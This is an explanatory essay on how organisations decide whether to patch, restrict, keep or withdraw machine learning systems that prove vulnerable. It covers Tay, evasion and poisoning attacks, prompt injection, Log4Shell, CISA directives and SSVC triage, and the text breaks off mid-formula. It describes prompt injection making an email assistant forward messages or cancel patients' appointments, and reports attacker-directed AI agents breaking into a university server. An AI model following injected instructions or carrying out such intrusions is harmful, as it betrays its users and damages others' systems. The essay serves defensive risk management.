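# How owners of machine learning systems respond when the systems prove more vulnerable than expected

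## What an owner must decide when a machine learning system proves vulnerable

Organisations sometimes find out after releasing a machine learning system that outsiders can manipulate it more easily than expected. The owner, meaning the organisation that answers for the consequences of the system and decides whether it runs, then has to repair it, restrict it, keep it running or switch it off. Often no complete repair exists. An early and widely publicised case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016.

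Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to imitate the speech of a young American woman and to learn from its conversations, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study. The company had some reason for confidence, because Xiaoice, its similar chatbot in China, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. But on Twitter, a group of users set out to make Tay offensive by sending it racist and sexist messages, and within hours Tay was posting such messages itself. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016). Microsoft first deleted individual tweets, then took the account offline about 16 hours after launch, when Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

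Two days after the launch came an apology from Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, which Vanian (2016) covered in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack, and that it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. (Microsoft did put Tay back online on 30 March, by accident, during a test, and quickly took it down again.)

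Switching off Tay was a relatively easy decision. Nobody relied on the chatbot for anything, so Microsoft needed no fallback. Microsoft both built and ran Tay, so no supplier or customer had a say. A bank whose fraud detector turns out to be easy to fool faces a harder decision, because switching the detector off also lets fraud through.

### How machine learning works and how people attack it

Developers build a machine learning model by giving a training algorithm a large number of examples. The algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. For a spam filter, the examples are emails that people have labelled as spam or harmless. After training, the model is deployed to sort emails it was not trained on. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, are trained in a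 similar way on enormous amounts of text, and they produce text instead of labels.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" to mean the model and the components around it, including the sensors, the software that prepares inputs and any fixed rules that act on the outputs. An owner who cannot fix the model can often still change these other components.

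An evasion attack targets a deployed model: the attacker crafts an input so that the model misjudges it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the textbook form. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input whose correct answer is *y*, and *A*(*x*) the attacker's altered version. The attack succeeds if

‖*A*(*x*) − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*,

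which is to say that the alteration stays below some small size ε and the model's answer is wrong. A fraudulent card payment that a screening model passes as genuine is an evasion in this sense. Real attackers need not respect the limit ε, however. Someone who writes malicious software does not care how much the file changes, provided that it still works and the detector rates it as harmless.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts material into the data a model learns from. Systems that keep learning after release are an obvious target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls Tay the first real-world example and also describes campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. Tay is an imperfect example, because many of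 its worst tweets came from a function that repeated users' words on request, and it is not publicly known whether Tay had learned that behaviour or Microsoft had built it in.

Other attackers want information. By querying a deployed model, they may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, that reveals the person's diagnosis. They may also build a working imitation of the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such theft is often a step towards stronger attacks, which an attacker can plan by knowing the model's inner workings.

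Prompt injection is peculiar to language models. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's interest. An assistant with access to a mailbox might forward private messages because an incoming email contained an instruction to do so. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 experts, traced the weakness to the architecture, arguing that the model processes every prompt identically, whoever wrote it, so only external safeguards can help. That conclusion is probably too strong, since Vassilev and colleagues list training methods that teach models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. But they concede that no current mitigation stops every technique, and they suggest that designers assume injection is possible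 wherever a model reads untrusted material. Users can also attack a language model directly, with requests worded to get past its misuse filter, the safeguard that blocks dangerous requests or answers.

### What an owner can do about a weakness

A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate its security policy. The definition that Musser and colleagues adopt allows that policy to be implicit, so Tay's susceptibility to being made to post racist tweets counts as a vulnerability even if Microsoft had no written rule against them.

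How much a vulnerability matters depends on how much access attackers have to the system and what they gain if they succeed. Both can differ greatly between two companies whose models are equally weak. Raff and colleagues contrast an internal model that customers never use with a fraud model that handles input from people who might want to fool it. They also distinguish attackers who know the full details of a model and its training data from those who can only submit inputs and see the answers.

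An owner can remediate a vulnerability by removing it, or mitigate it by making an attack less likely or less harmful while the vulnerability remains. One way to mitigate is a compensating control, a separate safeguard that limits the harm, such as a rule that an employee must approve every payment above a certain sum, whatever the model's output. NIST's glossary defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied."

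People use the terms "patching", "remediation" and "mitigation" inconsistently, which can mislead an owner. NIST's glossary defines *mitigation* both broadly, as any action intended to reduce risk, and narrowly, as temporarily reducing a vulnerability's impact or the chance that someone exploits it. Musser and colleagues add that machine learning engineers mostly do not distinguish between the three terms. So a customer whose supplier says it has "mitigated" a weakness should ask whether the weakness is still there.

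Security managers conventionally choose among four responses to a risk. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, set them out for ordinary software, using "mitigate" in the broad sense that includes patching. Each has a counterpart in machine learning:

| Response | Ordinary software | A machine learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Uninstall the vulnerable program | Microsoft takes Tay offline |
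| Mitigate | Patch the program, or isolate it behind a firewall | A company lets its email assistant draft messages, but only staff can send them |
| Transfer | Buy insurance, or rent the software from a vendor that handles the patching | A retailer replaces its own fraud model with a vendor's service, and the contract makes the vendor bear part of the losses |
| Accept | Rely on existing controls, or judge the possible damage too small to act on | A firm keeps a document sorter that only its own staff can feed |

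Souppaya and Scarfone remark that an organisation accepts risk by default when it uses software that might contain unknown flaws. Risk acceptance in the stricter sense is a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it. An owner that has never heard of evasion attacks runs the risk of them without having decided to accept it.

Transferring risk also has limits. An insurer can reimburse a hospital after an attack exposes a patient's diagnosis, but it cannot make the diagnosis secret again. Owners cannot count on the courts to decide who pays, either. Musser and colleagues observe that cases in the United States almost never produce a clear ruling on liability for security failings.

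Souppaya and Scarfone write that, for ordinary software, patching, updating or upgrading are the only responses that completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality. An owner who can do none of these must give up some of what the system does or accept some of the vulnerability. IT departments are familiar with this choice and have formal procedures for it, but for supported software they usually face it only until the vendor ships a patch, after days, weeks or months. The owner of a machine learning model may never get a patch. Meanwhile the risk tends to grow, because attackers are more likely to work on a weakness once it is public.

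### The 2022 workshop and the question it left open

In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center brought together industry security staff, academic researchers, lawyers and government officials. The organisers wanted to know how far ordinary security practice could cope with weaknesses in AI. Musser and colleagues published the results in April 2023 and named four differences between vulnerabilities in AI and in traditional software.

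1. An AI vulnerability generally arises from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers therefore struggle to predict it before they have trained the model, and they cannot test every input that a user might supply.
2. A "patch" may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive or impossible and can make the model worse at its ordinary work. Retraining rarely comes with a guarantee that it will not introduce new weaknesses. (Where the flaw lies in the surrounding system, a fix such as an input filter may be more straightforward.)
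3. Some vulnerabilities are short-lived or local. If an owner updates a model continually, or runs many slightly different versions on different devices, an attack on one version may fail on another. So may a defence.
4. People often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in the first place. Someone who wears sunglasses makes a face recognition system less reliable, but few would call that an attack.

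Because patches are scarce, Musser and colleagues predicted that developers and the organisations that deploy their models may be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online. They expected mitigation to become more common and remediation less common, especially where a model is part of a complex system and removing it could have unpredictable effects. System administrators already leave vulnerable software running when a patch would be difficult or slow to install.

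They then asked how an organisation should decide whether to take a vulnerable system or feature offline or keep it in place with mitigations, but did not answer. They wrote that they knew of no established process for weighing the related trade-off between a model's security and its performance.

This account dates from 2023. It describes what a group of informed people expected owners to do, and they had few cases to go on. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a collection of attacks on AI systems. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues could find only one there, the attack on Tay, that looked like a textbook attack by real outsiders. They thought the collection severely undercounted such attacks because companies have reason to keep quiet about them.

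*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of security testing for AI and for conventional software, reports that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities still lack known fixes. Researchers have studied evasion attacks on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Conventional software also has some long-lived flaws that cannot be patched, so the difference is one of degree. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. But those prompts may be very hard to find, and Vassilev and colleagues think that testing before release can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in.

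Raff and colleagues would dispute how much the missing patch matters. They argue that most companies don't need a model that resists attack, because they face too few attacks or have enough good alternatives outside the model. Such models also cost more to train and make more ordinary errors. Whether the argument holds for a given owner depends on the rate of attacks, the cost of each error and the accuracy lost by hardening the model, which a cost formula can combine. But under both their advice and the workshop's forecast, the owner knowingly runs a model that somebody could fool.

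Vassilev and colleagues say that how to decide whether to run a vulnerable system or stop it is "a key question" that their 2025 taxonomy deliberately leaves aside.

### Who can change what

An owner's choices depend heavily on whether it developed the model or bought access to it. A developer can retrain the model, alter its filters or withdraw it from everyone at once. A customer usually can't do any of these, but it can restrict the data and tools that the model reaches, add compensating controls, switch off a feature or stop using the product. The people whom the system affects bear part of the residual risk but take no part in the decision. They include loan applicants, patients whose records went into the training data and the Twitter users who read Tay's posts.

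CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, generally lets a product's owner define what counts as a vulnerability in that product. Musser and colleagues note that the owner of a machine learning product may be hard to identify, because one company may own a general-purpose model, a second the version adapted to a particular task, and a third the patent on the training algorithm.

Experts also disagree about who should be responsible for these weaknesses. The consensus among participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was that model developers have primary responsibility, but some anonymous commenters in the study disagreed. One argued that the vulnerability lies in the system, not the model, so whoever deploys the model must manage its security. Another called the consensus unrealistic because it is already difficult to hold ordinary software vendors responsible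 for their flaws. The first objection seems right about compensating controls, which only the deploying organisation can fit to its own business, but it is less convincing about weaknesses that organisation can neither see nor test for.

The customer's position therefore depends on what the developer tells it, and the workshop's participants reached no consensus on how soon to tell users about a flaw that cannot be patched. Security researchers normally keep a newly found flaw secret until the vendor has a patch ready. One participant argued that where no patch is possible, longer secrecy may serve society better, because publication mostly helps attackers. Another argued that secrecy is worthwhile because it gives the vendor time to write a patch, and that if no patch is coming, users should hear about the flaw promptly so that they can protect themselves.

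Vendors' published rules do not settle how an owner should respond. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws from outside researchers, found that 82% of vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI. According to the study, this is a sign that most vendors think their existing policies cover AI well enough. That may be right, but a vendor that had never considered the question would also have no AI-specific policy.

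The people affected by a system have even less say in the decision. Musser and colleagues ask whether owners could involve them while the system is still in development. They report wide support at the workshop for a minimum standard under which owners would generally tell people when an AI model is helping to decide something like their credit, housing or medical care. Many participants also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs, such as between security and performance, but many opposed publishing every vulnerability. Under such a standard, a loan applicant would learn that a model had assessed the application, and perhaps that the lender had given up some security for accuracy, but not necessarily that the lender knew of a way to fool the model.

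## How IT departments handle a publicised software flaw

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does. Java developers have built it into thousands of products, and organisations that buy those products often do not know it is there. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw, soon named Log4Shell, that let attackers use Log4j to run commands on other people's computers. Organisations that ran Log4j were better off than most owners of a weak machine learning model, because a patch came out after 16 days, but vulnerable copies were still in circulation four years later.

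### From discovery to emergency directive

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, maintain Log4j. They write their code in public, so outsiders could watch them prepare the repair before anyone could install it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel on major cyber incidents, reports that on 9 December a Chinese security company posted on the messaging service WeChat a partly redacted picture of a working attack, and Apache brought its release forward to the next day. It also reports that one technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable computers less than two hours after the flaw became public, and that five days later the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

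Analysts at NIST gave the flaw 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The attack was simple and required neither an account on the target system nor any action by a user. But such a score describes only the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that organisations that consulted CVSS during the emergency learned nothing from it about their own exposure or how an attack would affect their business.

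Many IT departments could not tell where they had Log4j, and Apache has no list of the people who use its software. Some organisations kept "software bills of materials", which list the components of a program, but none that the Board consulted had managed to use them to find vulnerable copies. After the first patch, researchers looked closely at Log4j and found more flaws. Apache released three further versions before the end of December, and a diligent IT department had to install each one.

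The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal agencies in the United States, stepped in on 17 December. CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* gave agencies until 5 pm on 23 December to do the following:

1. List every system that accepted data from the internet, together with the databases and other software behind it.
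2. Check each product in those systems against a public list of affected products.
3. Patch each affected product, mitigate the risk, or remove the product from the network.
4. Assume that attackers had already broken into the affected systems, and look for signs of them.

By 28 December each agency also had to report every affected product and which of the three actions in step 3 it had taken.

Many vendors had not yet built Apache's fix into their own products, so agencies often had nothing to install. For the long term, CISA accepted only patching or removal. An agency that could not remove an unpatched product had to apply temporary mitigations. CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02*, a companion page of technical advice, listed these mitigations, which included switching off the software, disabling the vulnerable feature, isolating the system on its own network, and placing a filter in front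 of it. CISA conceded that attackers would get past the filter but recommended one anyway because it would leave security staff with fewer alerts to examine.

CISA preferred the drastic options because it judged that, in most cases, an agency was better off with a limited outage at a time it chose than with one at a time an attacker chose. This reasoning depends on an attack being both likely and harmful, and CISA rated both the likelihood and the harm "extremely high" for Log4Shell. The argument would be much weaker for a flaw that nobody was exploiting.

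One federal department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw, and other organisations said the response had delayed important work, including the repair of other flaws. Installing the patch could also disrupt a working system. Yet the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. It is hard to tell whether the emergency work prevented the damage or the experts overestimated the danger, because many organisations kept no record of attacks through Log4j, and those that did rarely had to report them.

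CISA closed the emergency directive in April 2022, but the Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for "perhaps a decade or longer". So far that looks right. In 2022 about 40% of Log4j downloads were of versions with the flaw, according to research by the software company Sonatype that SC Media reported. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) put the share at roughly 13% of nearly 300 million downloads in 2025. Downloads are an imperfect guide to what is running, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. ITPro's *Log4j* cites a count by the security company Veracode, which found two years after the disclosure that 2.8% of some 38,000 applications using Log4j had a version with the original flaw.

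Sonatype attributes most downloads of vulnerable components to habit. Developers stop looking at a component once their program works, or they never learn that it was included with another component. Only around 0.5% of the vulnerable components they downloaded had no fix. Procedures that assume a patch exists therefore suit ordinary software well, and IT departments use the provisions for flaws without a patch much less often.

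### Who may decide to keep a vulnerable system running

In a US federal agency, a named senior manager, the authorising official, decides whether a system may run. The 2018 revision of NIST's Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37) sets out the procedure. After some preparation, the agency rates how much harm a failure of the system could do, selects security controls to match, puts them in place and has someone assess whether they work. The official then reads the assessment and a list of known weaknesses, with the dates by which staff plan to fix them. If the official finds the remaining risk acceptable, he or she signs an authorisation to operate, which may carry conditions or an end date. The agency then monitors the system, and the official can withdraw the authorisation if the risk grows.

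This is risk acceptance in the strict sense, and none of its steps requires a patch. An official could use the same procedure to decide about a fraud-detection model that criminals have learned to fool, but would need to know how well the controls around the model work, which is harder to establish for a model than for a firewall.

The fourth revision of NIST's SP 800-40, a patching guide by Souppaya and Scarfone, recommends that organisations plan for four situations. In the first two, a patch exists, and staff install it either on the normal schedule or as an emergency. In the third, attackers are active but there is no usable patch yet, so staff apply a temporary mitigation and undo it later if necessary. Log4Shell put many agencies in this position for weeks. In the fourth, the organisation has an asset it cannot patch, such as an old industrial controller. The guide recommends giving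 such assets lasting protection, for example by isolating them on the network, and regularly reviewing whether that protection is still good enough.

The owner of a language model that is open to prompt injection is in the fourth situation from the start. The standard advice is to isolate the system, which suits an old X-ray machine that works just as well on a closed network. This advice suits language models badly because an assistant that answers customers' emails, for example, is useful only if strangers can write to it.

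### The catalogue of exploited flaws and its deadlines

Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that researchers publish, so an IT department gains a lot by knowing which ones. CISA began its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) in November 2021, five weeks before Log4Shell became public, and ordered federal agencies to fix the flaws it listed. Agencies generally had two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws. CISA listed a flaw only if it had an ID in the CVE catalogue, there was reliable evidence that attackers were using it, and owners could take a clear action against it, such as installing an update.

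Those deadlines bind only federal agencies, and organisations as a whole take much longer. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the listed flaws once patches were available, and that about 8% remained open after a year. Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' systems from the outside, reported in the same year a median of about 174 days to fix a listed flaw, against 621 days for flaws not on the list. Some of that gap probably exists because attackers favour serious flaws, which owners would hurry to fix anyway.

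The directive now in force is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026. ExecutiveGov reported that it revoked two earlier directives, and CISA (2026) presented it as an improvement on the one that had created the catalogue. CISA says it is hurrying because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, agencies must start working to the new deadlines by 7 December 2026.

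Under the old directive a listed flaw simply had a due date. Now the deadline follows from four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* prints the deadline for all 16 combinations. Six of them show the range:

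| In the catalogue | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

IT departments have at most 14 days to fix a catalogued flaw. They can leave other flaws unfixed for years if outsiders cannot reach the system and the attack is hard to automate, even if a successful attack would give total control of the system.

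The law firm Wiley Rein, in its client alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called these timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also pointed out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws for which no patch is available. An agency that has severe difficulty with a particular patch is to contact CISA. The Log4Shell directive was more helpful because it gave agencies instructions for when no patch was available. FedRAMP does not require cloud providers to remediate a flaw fully if they mitigate it enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet.

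### The SSVC decision tree

Organisations outside the federal government can set their own priorities, and one widely known method is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. CVSS gives a flaw the same score for everybody, whereas SSVC bases the priority on each organisation's answers to a few questions about the flaw and its own situation. It has separate decision trees for software makers, for organisations that run the software, and for bodies such as CISA that warn others.

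CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* contains the tree for organisations that run software. (CERT/CC is the institute's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities.) An analyst answers four questions:

- **Exploitation.** Are attackers using the flaw? The answer is "active" if there is reliable public evidence that they are, "public proof of concept" if a method is public or well known, and "none" otherwise.
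- **Exposure.** How easily can attackers reach the system? It is "small" for a local program or a tightly controlled network, "controlled" if there are some restrictions, and "open" for something like a web or email server.
- **Automation.** Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Human impact.** How badly would an attack hurt people and the organisation's essential work? The scale runs from low to very high.

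The answers lead to one of four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means acting at the next regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting all resources into the fix and, if need be, pausing normal operations. Of the 72 possible combinations of answers, 42 are scheduled, 20 are out-of-cycle, 7 are defer and 3 are immediate. All three immediate cases involve a flaw that attackers are already using, on an openly reachable system, with high or very high human impact.

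These labels are examples, and an organisation may change them. CERT/CC accepts that two teams can assign different priorities to the same answers because one tolerates more risk, as long as each writes down its choice and sticks to it.

CISA has its own decision tree for flaws that concern government and critical infrastructure, with the outcomes Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Two rules in its guide (CISA, 2022) matter for machine learning. Analysts may not answer "unknown" and must make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. The priority also does not depend on whether a fix or workaround exists, although CISA wants analysts to record that information.

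### An ordinary flaw in a machine learning tool

On Monday 23 November 2026, CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool that helps people label medical images with AI, to the catalogue. It gave agencies until Thursday, which was Thanksgiving, to address it. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that an attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, told several AI agents to gain control of servers at East Asian universities. The agents spent about 16 hours on one server and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another, without success. On a third server, which ran MONAI Label, they found that an upload feature let them write files where they should not have been able to, and they took over the machine. They placed their first files on the server about 11 minutes after they began surveying the program.

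A hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs must follow CISA's directives because the department is a federal agency. If the hospital's research department used MONAI Label on a server reachable from the internet, exploitation would be active and exposure open in the SSVC tree. The attack would clearly count as automatable, since software agents carried it out by themselves. If the server held only research images, an attack would set back some studies but harm no patients, so human impact would be low and the priority would be out-of-cycle. If doctors relied on the tool for treatment and human impact were high, the priority would be immediate.

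The hospital can also make the flaw less urgent before it installs anything by moving the server to a tightly controlled internal network. This lowers the exposure rating to "small" and the priority to "scheduled". The federal deadline would not change, however. When attackers can automate exploitation of a listed flaw and gain total control through it, the deadline is three days and a check for a break-in is required, whether or not the system is publicly exposed.

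The procedure works well in this case. The flaw is listed in the catalogue, and a scanner or an inventory can find the affected servers. The fault is in ordinary code, not in the model inside MONAI Label, so a programmer can correct it.

### A prompt injection weakness with no patch

Now suppose the same hospital uses an assistant, built on a vendor's language model, that reads patients' emails and can move or cancel appointments. A researcher shows the hospital that instructions hidden in an email can make the assistant cancel other people's appointments, and the vendor has no patch.

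The four questions still have answers, though they take more thought:

| Question | MONAI Label | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Active | Public proof of concept |
| Exposure | Open | Open |
| Automation | Yes | Yes |
| Human impact | Low | High |
| Priority | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |

Nobody has reported a real attack on the assistant, but prompt injection is well known, and CERT/CC puts any flaw with a well-known method of exploitation in the middle category. Human impact is high because an attacker who cancelled hundreds of appointments would stop the hospital from doing essential work and could harm some patients. On automation, the hospital cannot be sure how reliably an attack would work. It could borrow FedRAMP's rule that cloud providers must assume attackers can automate an attack unless the providers have evidence to the contrary.

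If the vendor offered a filter that stops 19 out of 20 malicious emails, the hospital would still have to rate its exposure as "open", though it might be tempted to answer "controlled". Under CERT/CC's definition, a mitigation counts only if it reliably interrupts the attack, and an attacker whose email is stopped can send another.

The assistant thus gets the same priority as the MONAI Label server. The hospital must act at the next opportunity, working overtime if necessary, but it has nothing to install. CERT/CC designed the tree to rank patches, and the tree's unit of work is one patch or mitigation for one installed copy of a product. Where no remediation exists, CERT/CC advises mitigating the flaw, for instance by shutting down a service or adding controls, or else accepting the risk.

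The hospital could restrict the assistant to proposing changes for a receptionist to approve. If the receptionists check properly, an attack would do little more than waste their time, so human impact falls to "low" and the priority to "scheduled". The priority cannot fall further while patients can still write to the assistant, because none of the tree's eight combinations for an openly reachable system and a publicly known method of attack leads to "defer". Staff would therefore review the weakness at every maintenance session and find no patch. CERT/CC says that remediation finishes the analysis of a deployed system but mitigation does not. To take the item off the list, someone with authority has to accept the risk, and the tree does not cover when that is reasonable.

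The tree also omits what the hospital would lose by switching the assistant off. This was a minor omission for Log4Shell, where the usual remedy left the software working as before, but for the assistant it may be the most important consideration. A hospital with enough receptionists could withdraw the assistant tomorrow, while one that has already let its receptionists go might cause more missed appointments by withdrawing it than an attacker would.

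The federal directive helps even less. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes the answers to three of its four questions for every flaw with a CVE ID. Prompt injection as a general weakness of language models has no CVE ID, so the hospital would have to work out the answers itself. If it decided that the assistant was publicly exposed, that attackers could automate the attack and that they would gain partial control, it would have 14 days to remediate a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. CISA's older rule against answering "unknown" is also hard to apply here. CISA acknowledges that reasonable assumptions require reliable historical evidence, and there are few public records of attacks on AI systems.

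Several parts of the procedure carry over to machine learning systems. The hospital can keep an inventory of its models and the data and tools each can reach, name an official responsible for each system, and assess how exposed the system is and how much harm an attack would do. It can also restrict the assistant and then reassess the risk. But it lacks a fix that would close the case, and a rule for deciding what to do without one.

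### Vulnerability numbers for machine learning

Researchers at the institute that created SSVC saw some of these difficulties before chatbots became common. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs.

The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have a CVE ID, a standard identifying number. When federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners identify the version of a program and look up the matching CVE IDs. In practice, as Spring and colleagues put it, CVE IDs drive vulnerability management more than vulnerabilities do. The people responsible for responding to a flaw may therefore never hear of it if it has no CVE ID.

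They distinguished flaws at several levels. Programming mistakes in machine learning libraries, such as the MONAI Label flaw, cause no difficulty and already received CVE IDs. A trained model is fairly clearly a product, so its flaws could receive them too. The hardest case is a weakness in the training algorithm, which every model trained with it may inherit. The closest parallel they found was a broken encryption method, and security staff had little recent practice with those. The last important example they could think of dated from about 2008.

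Spring and colleagues found that the existing rules would allow CVE IDs for algorithms. The problem was that people expect a CVE ID to lead to a repair. When a communications standard has a flaw, a single CVE ID makes it clear that the standard's designers are responsible for fixing it. CERT/CC had already published a warning, without a CVE ID, that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's parameters. But gradient descent has no owner, and nobody knew how to repair it. Most published advice on defending such models had quickly proved inadequate.

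They concluded only that CVE IDs might help the researchers who discover these weaknesses start communicating with the people who run the systems, and in particular might acquaint the researchers with practical security. That seems right, but the hospital already knows that its assistant is vulnerable, and a CVE ID would leave it with the same choice. An ID would help more with weaknesses that the hospital has not heard about.

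In 2020, the catalogue of weakness types that accompanies the CVE list had one entry for attacks on machine learning, covering inputs that make a recognition system err. It now also has one for prompt injection, and vendors have assigned CVE IDs to particular prompt injection flaws in their products. The IDs are most useful when the vendor can change something around the model, such as which links an assistant may open. Models in general remain vulnerable to prompt injection, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has warned that the weakness may never go away completely.

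An authorising official can judge a system only against a list of safeguards, and NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, was not written with language models in mind. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "overlays", which select and adapt safeguards from that catalogue for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and in January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents.

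An overlay for agents could help the veterans' hospital considerably. The assessors would have something definite to test, such as whether the assistant can cancel an appointment without a receptionist's approval, and the official would have a better estimate of the residual risk. The official would still have to decide whether the assistant is worth that risk.

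## A formula for whether a vulnerable model is worth hardening or keeping

An official deciding whether an assistant is worth its risk can leave the model as it is, pay to make it harder to fool, or do without it. Raff and colleagues offer a formula for choosing between the first two options, as part of their argument that most companies don't need attack-resistant models. They first posted the formula in 2023 and published a revised version in 2025. It needs only school algebra, and a small extension covers the third option.

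### When a hardened model pays

Suppose an online retailer uses a model to approve or refuse refund requests, and some people send in false claims crafted to get past it. The retailer can harden the model, usually by adversarial training, which means adding such claims to the training data with the correct answers. Raff and colleagues explain that hardening lowers accuracy because hardened models do not use the many weak correlations that help ordinary models judge honest requests but that attackers can exploit.

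The formula uses these quantities:

- *A* is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- *p* is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- *z* is the accuracy lost by hardening, so the hardened model's accuracy is *A* − *z*.
- *c*ₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and *c*ₐ the cost of an error that an attacker caused.
- *D* is the extra cost of training the hardened model.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. They also assume that attacks have no special effect on the hardened model, which gets attacked requests wrong only as often as honest ones. Leaving *D* aside for now, the average cost of errors per request is

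ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

hardened model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Setting the two equal and solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy that the retailer should tolerate:

*z\** = *c*ₐ*pA* / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*)

The numerator is the loss that hardening prevents on attacked requests, assuming it doesn't reduce accuracy. The denominator is the loss from reduced accuracy, averaged over honest and attacked requests.

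If both kinds of error do equal harm, the formula reduces to *z\** = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces 1% attacks, *z\** is 0.95 percentage points, so a hardened version is worth having only if its accuracy exceeds 94.05%. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, *z\** rises to about 48 points, and a hardened model would be better even if it were right only about 47% of the time. When there are only two possible answers, random guessing is more accurate than that, so an owner who gets such a result should ask whether to use a model at all.

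The paper has two misprints, so anyone who wants to use the formula should derive it afresh. The second equation lacks a *z* after one *c*ₙ, and the third, which adds the training cost, has a minus sign instead of a plus. The results for equal costs are still correct. According to the formula, hardening helps least when the ordinary model is least accurate, since *z\** rises with *A*. The paper's remark that hardening helps most in that case is a more substantial mistake than the misprints.

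Training costs make hardening harder to justify. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at anywhere from $40 to $100,000 and say that a hardened one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. If both kinds of error cost the same amount *c*, hardening pays only when

*c* > *D* / (*pA* − *z*),

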